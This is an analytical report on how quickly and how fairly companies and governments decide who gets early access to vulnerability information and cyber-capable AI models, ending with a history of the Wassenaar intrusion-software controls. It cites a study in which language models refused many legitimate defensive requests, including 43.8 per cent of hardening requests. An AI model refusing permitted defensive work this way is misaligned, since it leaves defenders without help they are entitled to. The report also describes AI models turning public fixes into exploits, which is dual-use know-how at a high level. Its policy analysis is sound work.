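# Fair procedure and fast decisions about access to cyber capabilities

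## What is being decided, and why does speed conflict with fair procedure?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break into a system, steal from it or stop it working. Anyone who learns of a flaw early has time to repair it or to attack through it. Since spring 2026, early use of the strongest AI models has given much the same advantage, because they find flaws at a scale that human specialists cannot match. An access decision is a decision to give, refuse, limit or withdraw a party's early access to vulnerability information or to a cyber-capable AI model. Companies, software maintainers and governments all make these decisions, often under time pressure.

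Attacks on OpenEMR, a free health-record program, show how strong that pressure can be. An estimated 100,000 medical providers use the program, for more than 200 million patients. On November 8, 2026, the security firm VulnCheck published a batch of vulnerabilities in it, and the first attacks came the next day. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the firm had counted 1,053 attacks by November 27. In under four minutes, one attacker took the database password, planted a test file and checked that it was there. All these attacks hit decoy servers that VulnCheck had put online to attract them, so the count shows how quickly attackers moved but not how many real clinics they reached.

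Suppose that a maintainer of another widely used hospital record system reads about this and writes to an AI company. The company has a model that finds vulnerabilities far better than anything on general sale, and it lets only selected organisations use it. The maintainer wants to use the model to find flaws in the hospital software before attackers do. The company wants to know whether the writer really maintains the project, who else could use the account, how well the project protects its own computers, and what will happen to any flaws the model finds. Getting proper answers might take two weeks. The applicant's own word is weak evidence. *Attackers move swiftly to exploit flaws in OpenEMR* (Starks, 2026) reports that one of the OpenEMR attackers described itself as an "authorised lab" while attacking decoys in five countries.

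### The life of a vulnerability

A flaw can stay in a program for years after somebody writes the faulty code. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found a flaw that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Today, an honest discoverer usually reports a flaw privately to the vendor or maintainer, who confirms it and writes a patch. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, gives the vendor a fixed period to prepare a fix before the public is told. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes it as the de facto standard. When several organisations need to prepare at once, they may agree on a disclosure embargo, a promise to keep the flaw secret within a chosen group until a set date.

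Public disclosure follows, normally with a CVE identifier, a number in a common international register. The patch is usually out by then, though *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated repair, notes that urgency or an uncooperative vendor can bring disclosure forward. Specialists call a flaw a zero-day until a patch exists. Disclosure informs defenders and attackers at the same time, and exploitation often follows. The last step is for each user to install the fix, which hospitals are slow to do. In *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, technology chiefs told Becker's Hospital Review about clinical systems that must stay running, long upgrade cycles, and old platforms that will never get a patch. The vulnerability window is the time during which attackers can exploit a flaw on a system because no fix exists or nobody has installed it. It closes at different times in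 different hospitals, and never closes on some machines.

Exploitation can begin at any stage of this sequence, including before the patch, before disclosure, or before anyone but attackers knows of the flaw. A gatekeeper in a hurry can also seldom tell from public records how far a case has gone. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) searched open records for the date of each stage in 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They could date disclosure for 98 per cent and found dated evidence of a patch for 15.7 per cent, though a patch may exist even where they found no date. They could not find the date on which someone told the vendor for any of them. Official warnings are incomplete too. On November 30, three weeks after the first attacks, the KEV catalogue, in which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists vulnerabilities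 known to have been exploited, contained no OpenEMR flaw.

### Why one capability serves attack and defence

The company in the example faces a hard decision because the model's output can help attackers as well as defenders. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how a user gives Mythos Preview a program and a short instruction, and the model then searches the code for likely weak points, tests each one, and reports its findings with a working exploit, meaning code or input that triggers the flaw. A maintainer needs the exploit to confirm that the flaw is real and to check that the patch closes it, but an attacker can use the same exploit to attack a hospital. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how AI developers might favour defenders, makes the same observation about automated penetration testing, in which a tool attacks a network to find its weak points.

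The wording of a request also doesn't reveal its purpose. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how three language models from 2024 responded to 2,390 legitimate requests that student teams had written while defending live systems in a US competition. The models refused 12.2 per cent of all the requests and 43.8 per cent of those about system hardening, which means closing off weak settings before an attack. They refused 21.8 per cent of requests in which students said they had authority to do the work, against 11.6 per cent of the rest. When the researchers removed those statements from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7 per cent. These models are old, and refusing a request matters less than refusing an application, but the same problem arises in admission. Honest and dishonest applicants can write the same letter, so whoever decides has to look for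 evidence outside it.

Some companies restrict everyone first and make exceptions afterwards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) cites dual use as the reason the company's generally available models block most cyber work, and describes three tiers of wider access for vetted security professionals. According to Johnson's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026), OpenAI pairs a limited release of the model with identity checks and extra monitoring. A refusal therefore matters more to the hospital maintainer, who may be left with only a tool that blocks much of the work.

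### Four access decisions

Telling someone about a flaw is the hardest kind of access decision to reverse, because nobody can make the recipient forget it. The teller also can't control what the recipient does next. NHS England, for example, closed public access to code repositories after receiving reports of vulnerabilities found through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme. OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* criticises this response, citing government guidance that publicly funded code should stay open by default.

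In the hospital example, the decision is whether to admit an applicant to a restricted model. Admission lets the applicant find many flaws, including flaws in other people's software. A company can close the account later, but the applicant will still know about any flaws already found. The company can also offer something short of admission. In October 2026 Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models, so the decision becomes one about telling a maintainer what a scan found. Outside firms can do similar work. SecurityWeek's *38 Vulnerabilities Found in OpenEMR Medical Software* describes how the security firm Aisle searched OpenEMR with an automated analyser, in partnership with OpenEMR's developers, who patched everything it found. This helped, but not for long, as more than 100 further OpenEMR vulnerabilities became public in November.

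When a gatekeeper widens a programme, it decides about a whole class of applicants and has to settle criteria as well as names. Before June 2026, the chief digital officer of a Florida hospital group complained that health care appeared to be absent from Glasswing's partner list. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) then announced about 150 new organisations, in sectors including health care, after several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before it got access. A bad criterion shuts out many defenders at once, and some of them may never learn that they were considered.

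Withdrawing access takes a tool from people who may have built their defences around it. In June 2026 Anthropic took two new models offline to comply with a US government directive. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the government let a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers use one of them again two weeks later. A gatekeeper who suspects misuse has good reason to cut off access without warning, but a wrongly suspected defender then loses protection immediately.

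### Two errors, and who bears them

A gatekeeper can err by admitting a dangerous party or by refusing a legitimate defender. A party can be dangerous without meaning harm. *Asymmetry by Design* points out that defenders with access to powerful models become valuable targets, so an honest maintainer with a poorly protected account may give an intruder the same access. Most of the harm from a wrong admission falls on third parties, such as the hospitals, patients and companies affected by the intruder's attacks. The gatekeeper also faces blame, and perhaps liability, because such an attack may be traceable to its decision.

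A wrong refusal harms the maintainer and everyone who runs the maintainer's software, but this harm is much harder to see. If attackers later break into a hospital through a flaw the model would have found, few people will connect the break-in with an unanswered application. *Asymmetry by Design* calls the wider danger an "offensive overhang", in which attackers obtain similar capabilities elsewhere while defenders go without. Mosk's study gives some idea of how much access helps. The large US firms that Anthropic admitted more than doubled their disclosures of vulnerabilities relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without access. The share of their flaws exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, from a starting rate of 1.4 per cent. Anthropic chose those firms, and they were already among the best equipped in the world, so a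 small hospital project might not see the same effect, but the results are still evidence that refusing access can do harm.

A gatekeeper is more likely to be blamed for wrongly admitting an applicant than for wrongly refusing one, so a cautious gatekeeper will probably refuse too many. A company that wants customers has a motive to admit too many, at least among applicants who can pay.

Whether to admit an applicant depends on the probability *p* that the applicant is dangerous, the harm *H* from admitting a dangerous one, and the protection *B* lost by refusing a legitimate one. Admission has the better expected outcome when *p* × *H* is less than (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently when *p* is below *B* / (*B* + *H*). If *H* is nine times *B*, the gatekeeper should admit only applicants whose probability of being dangerous is under one in ten. Checks help by moving *p* towards zero or one,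 but they take time. While attacks are under way, *B* shrinks every day because late protection prevents less harm, and a legitimate applicant who waits two weeks has in effect been refused for two weeks. Nobody can measure *H* or *B* with much precision, but limiting what the applicant may do lowers *H*, so partial access is often worth considering.

### What procedure adds

A procedural safeguard is a step that guards against error or abuse in a decision. Most of the safeguards below come from the ordinary practice of courts and public administration, and each addresses a particular way a decision can go wrong.

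| Safeguard | What it is | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The decider tells the affected party what it plans to do or has done. | Parties who cannot object or prepare because they do not know |
| Written reasons | The decider records the facts and the rule it relied on. | Arbitrary choices, and justifications invented afterwards |
| Chance to respond | The affected party can correct the facts and argue its case. | Factual mistakes, such as taking a real maintainer for an impostor |
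| Consultation | The decider asks people with knowledge or a stake before it settles a rule. | Blind spots, such as a partner list without hospitals |
| Independent review | Someone with no interest in the outcome examines the decision. | Favouring a customer or shutting out a rival |
| Appeal | The affected party can ask another person or body to change the decision. | Errors that the original decider will not admit |
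| Expiry | The decision lapses on a set date unless the decider renews it. | Emergency measures that become permanent through neglect |
| Publication | The decider makes the decision, or the rule behind it, public. | Secret favours and unequal treatment of similar cases |

Several of these steps take other people's time, which an attacker can use. Attackers can also learn where to look from a published explanation that a hospital system needs urgent help, and notice gives a suspected intruder a chance to copy what they can. One way around both the delay and the need for secrecy is to review the decision once an urgent measure is in force, through a hearing, appeal or reconsideration. Such a review can correct the decision for the future, but it cannot return the days a wrongly refused defender has lost or recall an exploit from someone who should never have had it.

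### Who decides

In the example, a private company decides whether the hospital maintainer gets access. Maintainers also make access decisions whenever they choose whom to tell about an unpatched flaw. Public bodies also take part. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, national incident response teams help people who report vulnerabilities, contact the organisations concerned, and negotiate disclosure timelines when a flaw affects several organisations.

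These deciders owe different duties. A public authority generally needs a legal basis for what it does, has to follow set procedures, and may have to defend its decision in court. In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process applies to government but, with narrow exceptions, not to private companies. A company may largely choose its customers, within the limits of contract, competition and anti-discrimination law, so a refused maintainer may have no right even to an explanation. It is less clear which duties apply when a government chooses a company's customers. In June 2026 OpenAI released a new model only to the roughly 20 customers that the Trump administration had approved. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected: "No law. No process. No oversight." An applicant left off such a list would struggle to know whether to complain to the company or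 to the government.

The hospital maintainer needs an answer within days, perhaps hours, and is entitled to expect that it will not be based on a mistake or favouritism. Which procedural safeguards can a gatekeeper keep at that speed, and who can hold it to account afterwards if it decides wrongly?

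## How quickly are vulnerabilities exploited, and which deadline does an access decision face?

The most widely quoted measure of attackers' speed is time to exploit, as calculated by Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins. It is the number of days between the release of a patch and the first known exploitation of the flaw, averaged over the flaws of a given period. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average of 63 days for 2018 and minus one day for 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates minus seven days for 2025, meaning that attackers started, on average, a week before the patch came out. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an analysis from the venture capital firm a16z, gives 44 days for 2020–21, 32 for 2021–22 and five for 2023.

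The latest figure is an average over a narrow set of cases, and a few of them can change it a lot. It therefore doesn't establish that all deliberation is pointless, even though, by that figure, a gatekeeper who decided within an hour of the patch would still be a week late.

### How the average turned negative

Mandiant's analysis for 2023 starts from 138 vulnerabilities that it knows attackers have used, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Attackers used 97 of them as zero-days and the other 41 only after a patch was out. The average time to exploitation leaves out flaws that nobody has exploited, because they have no date of first exploitation. It therefore measures how quickly attackers exploit the flaws they use, but not how likely a flaw is to be exploited.

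A mean is also sensitive to extreme cases. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it. The mean is (9 × 3 − 97) / 10 = −7 days, the same as Mandiant's estimate for 2025, even though defenders had three days to install the patch for nine of the ten flaws. The real distribution is surely less lopsided than this, but we can't tell that from the mean alone.

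The dates are also uncertain. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant: 70% of Exploited Vulnerabilities in 2023 Were Zero-Days* notes that victims and vendors often don't disclose the date of first exploitation, or give only a month or a quarter, so some of Mandiant's dates are estimates. Data for the latest year are always incomplete. A report from March 2026 cannot count a 2025 flaw that attackers first use that summer, and omitting such late cases makes attackers look faster than they are. Other errors make attackers look slower, such as when exploitation is discovered late. Extortion emails about a flaw in Oracle's business software arrived in September 2025, and Mandiant then found evidence of exploitation as early as August.

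The number of zero-days exploited each year has hardly changed, so it probably doesn't explain the negative mean. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 for 2025, Mandiant counted 97 for 2023, and the yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100 for about five years. These counts include only attacks that somebody detected and disclosed. If they are roughly right, the twelve-day fall in the mean has another cause, such as earlier use of each zero-day or faster attacks once a patch is out.

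The negative mean does show that, for many of the flaws attackers use, the first victims have no patch to install. Only a warning before the patch could have helped them. Everyone else may still have time, because the first known attack often comes from one or two groups and others follow later. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before Microsoft patched it in July 2025, and three more did so afterwards. An organisation that escaped the early attacks could still have gained a good deal from prompt help in late July.

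### How few flaws attackers use

The security firm Rapid7 confirmed that attackers exploited 146 newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity in 2025, up from 71 in 2024 and seven in 2022 (*Decoding the Accelerated Cyber Attack Cycle*, 2026). The 146 were about 0.8 per cent of the roughly 18,100 such flaws disclosed in 2025.

The median time from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's KEV catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5.0, and the mean fell from 61.0 days to 28.5. The mean is much higher because a minority of flaws are listed late. A listing date only roughly indicates when attacks began, since CISA needs evidence of exploitation before it lists a flaw. Part of the drop could also reflect quicker work at CISA. The figures exclude flaws that are never listed.

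Over longer periods the exploited share is larger but still small. Ezra and Zhang cite an estimate that attackers have been observed exploiting about 6 per cent of published vulnerabilities. Even among the 2023 vulnerabilities with a public exploit, 72 per cent had no known exploitation when Mandiant studied them.

So most decisions about who may learn of a flaw concern one that attackers will probably never use, but the gatekeeper can't be sure which flaws those are. Prediction scores help somewhat. In 2024, Rapid7 found 338 flaws that scored at least 0.7 on a standard scale of likely exploitation and had no confirmed attacks. In 2025 it found only 65, which suggests that attackers now soon exploit most of the flaws that look attractive to them. A gatekeeper could use such scores to pick out the cases that need an answer today, but a flaw that is still secret has no score.

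### How long defenders take to install fixes

The median time to patch a KEV-listed flaw fully rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 in 2025, according to the 2026 edition of Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report*, a yearly study of security incidents. CyberScoop, a trade news site, quotes the passage, and many accounts of the patching problem repeat the 43-day figure, though Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* mistakenly calls it a mean. The more than 13,000 organisations Verizon studied fully fixed only 26 per cent of the listed flaws, down from 38 per cent. According to Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, the security firm Qualys contributed more than a billion anonymised patching records, covering four yearly editions.

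The median probably understates how long organisations take to fix these flaws. If they fully fixed only 26 per cent, they can't have fixed half by day 43, so the median presumably leaves out flaws that stayed open. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that the median organisation had 16 KEV-listed flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 in 2024, so the slowdown need not mean that anyone is working less hard.

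Some systems are patched much faster. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed update service, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of the devices in a fleet and forces a restart on day 11. Hospitals tend to patch slowly. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted 81 of the 236 hospital trusts in England, 59 days after Microsoft had released the patch.

### What AI has changed

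AI did not cause the fall in Mandiant's series. The mean turned negative before AI agents were in wide use, and Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Since then, the change has been in the period after a fix becomes public. A published fix shows a skilled reader roughly where the flaw was, but turning that into a working exploit used to take an expert weeks. In a 2020 analysis, Mandiant found that 16 of 25 such flaws had taken a month or more to exploit.

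*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how far Anthropic's models shorten this work. Given 18 security fixes for the Firefox browser, Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for eight of the flaws, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Firefox's developers had published these fixes in its source code a median of 19 days before releasing them to users. From 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code is secret, the model again produced eight exploits, at about $2,000 each.

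The model failed on more than half of the flaws in both tests. The Firefox tests covered only one component of the browser, and an attacker still has to find targets and avoid detection. But "weeks" is an outdated estimate of the time between a public fix and a usable exploit.

Few people could use Mythos Preview when Anthropic ran these tests, but that mattered less by autumn. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a similar test for the research group Epoch AI. It used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Starting from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours for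 each version, and the fastest attempt took 12. Computing cost about $1,000 per version.

That price excludes preparation, which cost them more than $100,000. They spent about the same amount again on Google's Chrome browser, without success. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on another flaw that Mozilla has since patched, so the same result might be harder to get today.

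Criminals have already worked at this pace. Ezra and Zhang describe an investigation by the security firm GreyNoise into attacks on PaperCut, a print-management program common in schools. At the end of August 2026, one operator used a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to attack two flaws that had become public four days earlier. The agents started from an empty workspace and made their first break-in in less than four hours. GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools.

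Once a flaw or its fix is public, a defender should expect to have days at most, and perhaps only hours, before attackers exploit the flaw. Anyone who wants to give defenders a head start has to decide on access before publication.

### How long a capability stays restricted

A company that limits access to a model is trying to hold back a general ability to find flaws, and the time it can gain depends on how soon attackers can download an equally good model. In October 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4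 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165. They advise caution because some scores rest on only a few tests.

Other estimates are close to this one. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute used its own tasks and simulated networks, and tested an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed US models. A study by Lyptus Research put the lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

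The lag may have shortened since October. On December 3, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier. His comparison covers general ability rather than cyber skill, but Ament and colleagues had already seen early test results suggesting that Kimi K3.1 Pro might beat GLM-5.3 at exploiting flaws. A careful gatekeeper would plan on a lag of three to seven months and allow for surprises, since AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

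AISI describes the lag before open-weight models catch up as preparation time for defenders, and those several months are worth having if defenders can use them. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, therefore goes too far in concluding from the progress of open-weight models that the argument over restricting Mythos no longer matters. Uren's argument does count against taking up most of those months with deciding who gets access.

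Sometimes the lead is far shorter because the developer plans to publish the model anyway. Z.ai said in August that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened safety controls and let selected security partners use the model (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). A two-week check of an applicant would be reasonable elsewhere, but here it would have used up the whole lead.

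### Which deadline applies to which decision

The evidence so far describes three deadlines. The exploitation deadline is the moment attackers start to use a particular flaw. It tends to fall within hours or days of publication, and for zero-days it has passed before the patch appears. The installation deadline is the last day a fix can come out and still reach most machines before an expected attack. By Verizon's median, that is at least six weeks before the attack. The diffusion deadline is the day anyone can download a model as capable as the restricted one, perhaps three to seven months after the restricted model first appears.

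For a restricted model, the time left for deciding is the lead minus the time needed to find and repair flaws and install the fixes. Suppose the lead is 180 days, a maintainer needs 30 days to find and repair the worst flaws, and users need 43 days to install the fixes. The gatekeeper then has 107 days to decide. If the lead is only 93 days, as in Raschka's estimate, the gatekeeper has 20. The 30 days are a guess, and 43 is too few for many hospitals, but a two-week check fits in either case. A three-month appeal fits only with the 180-day lead, and then only if the applicant has access during the appeal or applied on the day the model appeared.

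The belief that access decisions must be made in days is therefore right for some of them and wrong for others.

| Access decision | Deadline that applies | Time for deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a party about a flaw | Exploitation, once attackers know of the flaw or its fix is public | Hours to days |
| Admitting an applicant to a restricted model | Usually diffusion; exploitation if the applicant's software is under attack | Weeks; days during an attack |
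| Widening a programme | Diffusion | Weeks, sometimes a few months |
| Withdrawing access | Exploitation if the gatekeeper suspects misuse; otherwise diffusion at most | Hours for suspected misuse; otherwise weeks |

The case for a fast decision is clearest when the decision is whether to tell somebody about a flaw. A disclosure embargo can leave time to prepare while the flaw is secret and nobody is exploiting it, though an attacker may find it independently. A leak, as with the PHP flaws of October 2026, can create an emergency overnight.

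Widening a programme is at the other extreme, because no single flaw forces a company to settle its criteria for hospitals or water utilities within days. Each week spent on the criteria does shorten the lead that new members are supposed to use, but a week or two of consultation to avoid a bad criterion is a modest part of even a 93-day lead.

The deadline for withdrawing access depends mainly on the reason for the withdrawal. If a gatekeeper suspects that an intruder controls an account, and the tool can produce an exploit in an hour, there is no time for a hearing before access is cut off. Withdrawing access because of a policy change or doubts about a whole group of customers is less urgent. At most, that decision faces the diffusion deadline, since cutting customers off achieves little once they can download an equivalent tool.

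The current attacks on OpenEMR don't by themselves make the hospital maintainer's application urgent, because they followed the publication of flaws in OpenEMR, and nobody has published any in the maintainer's own program. Unless there are signs of an attack on that program, the diffusion deadline applies, and the company can spend two weeks checking who is asking. If somebody publishes flaws in the program tomorrow, or attackers start exploiting one, the same application needs an answer within a day or so.

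### When faster access would not help

Access to a model protects patients only after the maintainer has fixed the vulnerabilities it finds and hospitals have installed the fixes. With the same rough numbers, a company that cuts its check from ten days to two shortens the whole process by about a tenth, from 83 days to 75. A faster check saves no patching time for an old machine that will never receive a patch. In such cases the company gives up most of its checking for very little extra protection, and its effort might do more good helping hospitals install fixes.

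Finding flaws faster can make matters worse for a while, because each published fix gives attackers a starting point against everyone who has not installed it. The tests on Firefox and Windows show how easily a model can now use that starting point. If a maintainer publishes fifty fixes in a month, hospitals that update twice a year are left with fifty better-known flaws until they next update. The Center for Internet Security argues that reports of flaws are outgrowing maintainers' capacity to deal with them, and that the backlog has already forced well-known schemes for receiving reports to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

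Firefox is the best argument for early admission. Mozilla writes its own fixes and the browser downloads them automatically, so a flaw that a model finds early can be gone from most machines within weeks. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes its improved results partly to more capable models and partly to better techniques for directing them, which its engineers developed over a few months. A maintainer admitted late misses the time to develop such techniques as well as the findings. Early admission helps maintainers like Mozilla most, and an application form could include a question about how soon users normally install a fix to help identify them.

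Slow patching is a weaker excuse for delay when the decision is whether to warn a hospital about a flaw that attackers are already using. The hospital may be months away from a patch, but it can disconnect the affected system or block outside connections the same day.

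## How long do consultation and appeal take, and when are they worth the delay?

Most ordinary government procedures are too slow to meet the deadlines for access decisions. When a US agency makes a rule, it normally publishes a proposal, invites anyone to comment, and then issues a final version with reasons. In 2009 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined 16 such rules and found that they took about four years on average. The fastest took about a year and the slowest nearly 14. The sample was small, and GAO had only limited information about the rules' timing.

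Consultation doesn't account for all of this time. An agency sometimes announces that it is considering a rule and asks for views before drafting a proposal. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* found that economically significant rules with this extra round took 4.4 years on average, twice as long as those without it. But Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) points out that agencies may add the round because a rule is complicated or contentious, in which case it would have been slow anyway.

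Agencies can also move faster by issuing an interim final rule, which they publish without a prior proposal and often open to comment afterwards. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) found that agencies justified about 71 per cent of major interim final rules by citing "good cause", meaning that prior comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. GAO reviewed 128 rules from January 2013 to January 2025, of which 116 were major interim final rules and 12 were issued by another fast route. Of the 128, 55 dealt with COVID-19.

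An export licence is a closer parallel to an access decision, because officials decide whether one party may supply one item to another. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes most of these decisions. If BIS refers an application to other agencies, they have 30 days to make a recommendation, and disagreements go to one committee and then, if necessary, to a second. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* gives an average of 62 days for the roughly 30,500 applications processed in 2025, up from 60 days in 2024 but below the statutory benchmark of 90. The average for fiscal 2023 was 38 days, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*.

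BIS mentions a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025. In a letter the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted in July, senators blamed the bureau's leadership and the loss of about a fifth of the Commerce Department's staff. But most of the rise had happened by 2024, so neither explanation accounts for it.

The average also covers only applications that BIS has processed, so pending applications do not raise it. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), a survey of companies, found that some applications had been pending for one to two years. A gatekeeper who promises an answer "within two months on average" could keep that promise while never answering the hardest applications.

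The length of an appeal is harder to estimate. US freedom-of-information law gives agencies 20 working days to decide an appeal against a refusal to release records. Agencies such as EXIM, the federal export-credit bank, report how many appeals have exceeded the limit. The limit doesn't show how long appeals actually take, and a dispute about records is simpler than one about who can be trusted with exploits. The three-month appeal in the earlier calculation is therefore only an assumption.

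### The export controls on intrusion software

One attempt to control hacking tools took more than eight years, and consultation changed it a great deal. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces it to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement to add such tools to its control lists. The arrangement's 41 member states agree on which weapons and dual-use goods should need an export licence. It has no power to bind its members, who put the agreed lists into their own law. Changing a list requires consensus at a yearly meeting in December.

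The 2013 text defined "intrusion software" as software that is designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections, and that also either takes or alters data or makes a program run outside instructions. The members left intrusion software itself uncontrolled so that researchers could keep exchanging samples. They controlled the systems and programs used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it, and the technology for developing it, including technical know-how.

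In October 2014, before the United States had drafted any rules, security researchers Bratus, Capelis and colleagues argued in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security* that ordinary defensive programs do the same things as intrusion software. Microsoft's Detours library, for example, diverts a program from its normal path so that engineers can patch or monitor it while it runs. The researchers suggested controlling software that secretly sends data out of a computer, since surveillance is impossible without that step.

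BIS published its proposal in the Federal Register on May 20, 2015. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed to require a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. BIS would by default refuse a licence for anything that had or supported zero-day exploit capabilities. The law did not require BIS to consult, because the rule concerned military and foreign affairs, but the bureau took comments for two months. It asked whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research, and received 264 comments.

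Google said it would need thousands of export licences, perhaps tens of thousands, because emails, bug reports and even conversations about a flaw could count as exports (Martin and Willis, 2015). BIS processed about 30,500 applications from all exporters in 2025. A researcher who needed a licence to report a flaw abroad would wait 62 days at the current average, while attackers can now turn a public fix into an exploit within hours. Google argued that nobody should ever need a licence to report a bug to the people who can fix it.

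BIS had also said in its guidance that it knew of no defensive products the rule would cover except penetration-testing tools, and it invited examples. Bratus (2015) supplied several, including sandboxes for studying malicious software safely, tools for recovering files from ransomware, and programs that automatically generate exploits to prove that a flaw is real. Bratus, who taught at Dartmouth College, added that the rule would restrict discussions with the college's foreign graduate students, since US law can treat sharing information with a foreign national as an export.

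Privacy International read the proposal more narrowly, arguing in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that it did not restrict researching, developing or selling exploits. EFF (2015), a digital-rights group, thought the US version went much further than the British one, so some of the trouble may have come from American drafting.

The objections reached Congress. At a January 2016 hearing, recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *Wassenaar* (2016), Representative Jim Langevin praised BIS for its openness and asked it to bring in outside views "from the outset" next time. Representative Michael McCaul was harsher about the State Department, which he said had agreed to the 2013 text without consulting the people it affected.

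By then, BIS could not correct the text alone, because the other members had also agreed to it. On March 1, 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote that the United States had proposed dropping the control on technology for developing intrusion software, according to Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*. Defense Daily's *U.S. Unsuccessful In Renegotiating Wassenaar International Intrusion Software Export Controls* reported that the December meeting ended without agreement.

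A year later the members accepted a narrower text. It controls software for the "command and control" of intrusion software, rather than anything that communicates with it, and exempts programs that only deliver ordinary updates. It also exempts technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Katie Moussouris, a technical adviser to the US delegation, wrote in The Hill that the security industry could now "breathe easier". The text kept the broad definition of intrusion software, which the researchers had wanted changed.

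### The later US rule

The United States turned this agreement into a rule in October 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) created License Exception ACE, which lets exporters send the controlled tools to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception does not cover embargoed countries, many foreign governments, or buyers the exporter has reason to know will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission. Under the technology control, exporters need no licence to share technical knowledge with anyone for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. The eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, as in force in August 2026, gives private hospitals favourable treatment even in some countries where most other private buyers would need a licence.

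This time BIS received only 12 comments. According to Federal Register (2022), it responded by delaying the start of the rule by 45 days, to March 7, 2022, and clarifying who counts as a government user. It refused to drop the licence requirement for people acting on behalf of certain governments, because those governments could otherwise obtain the tools through them. In May it corrected two drafting errors, one of which had made the exception wider than intended. Google had asked in 2015 for a simple flowchart showing when a licence is needed, and BIS now publishes one, the *License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) Flowchart*.

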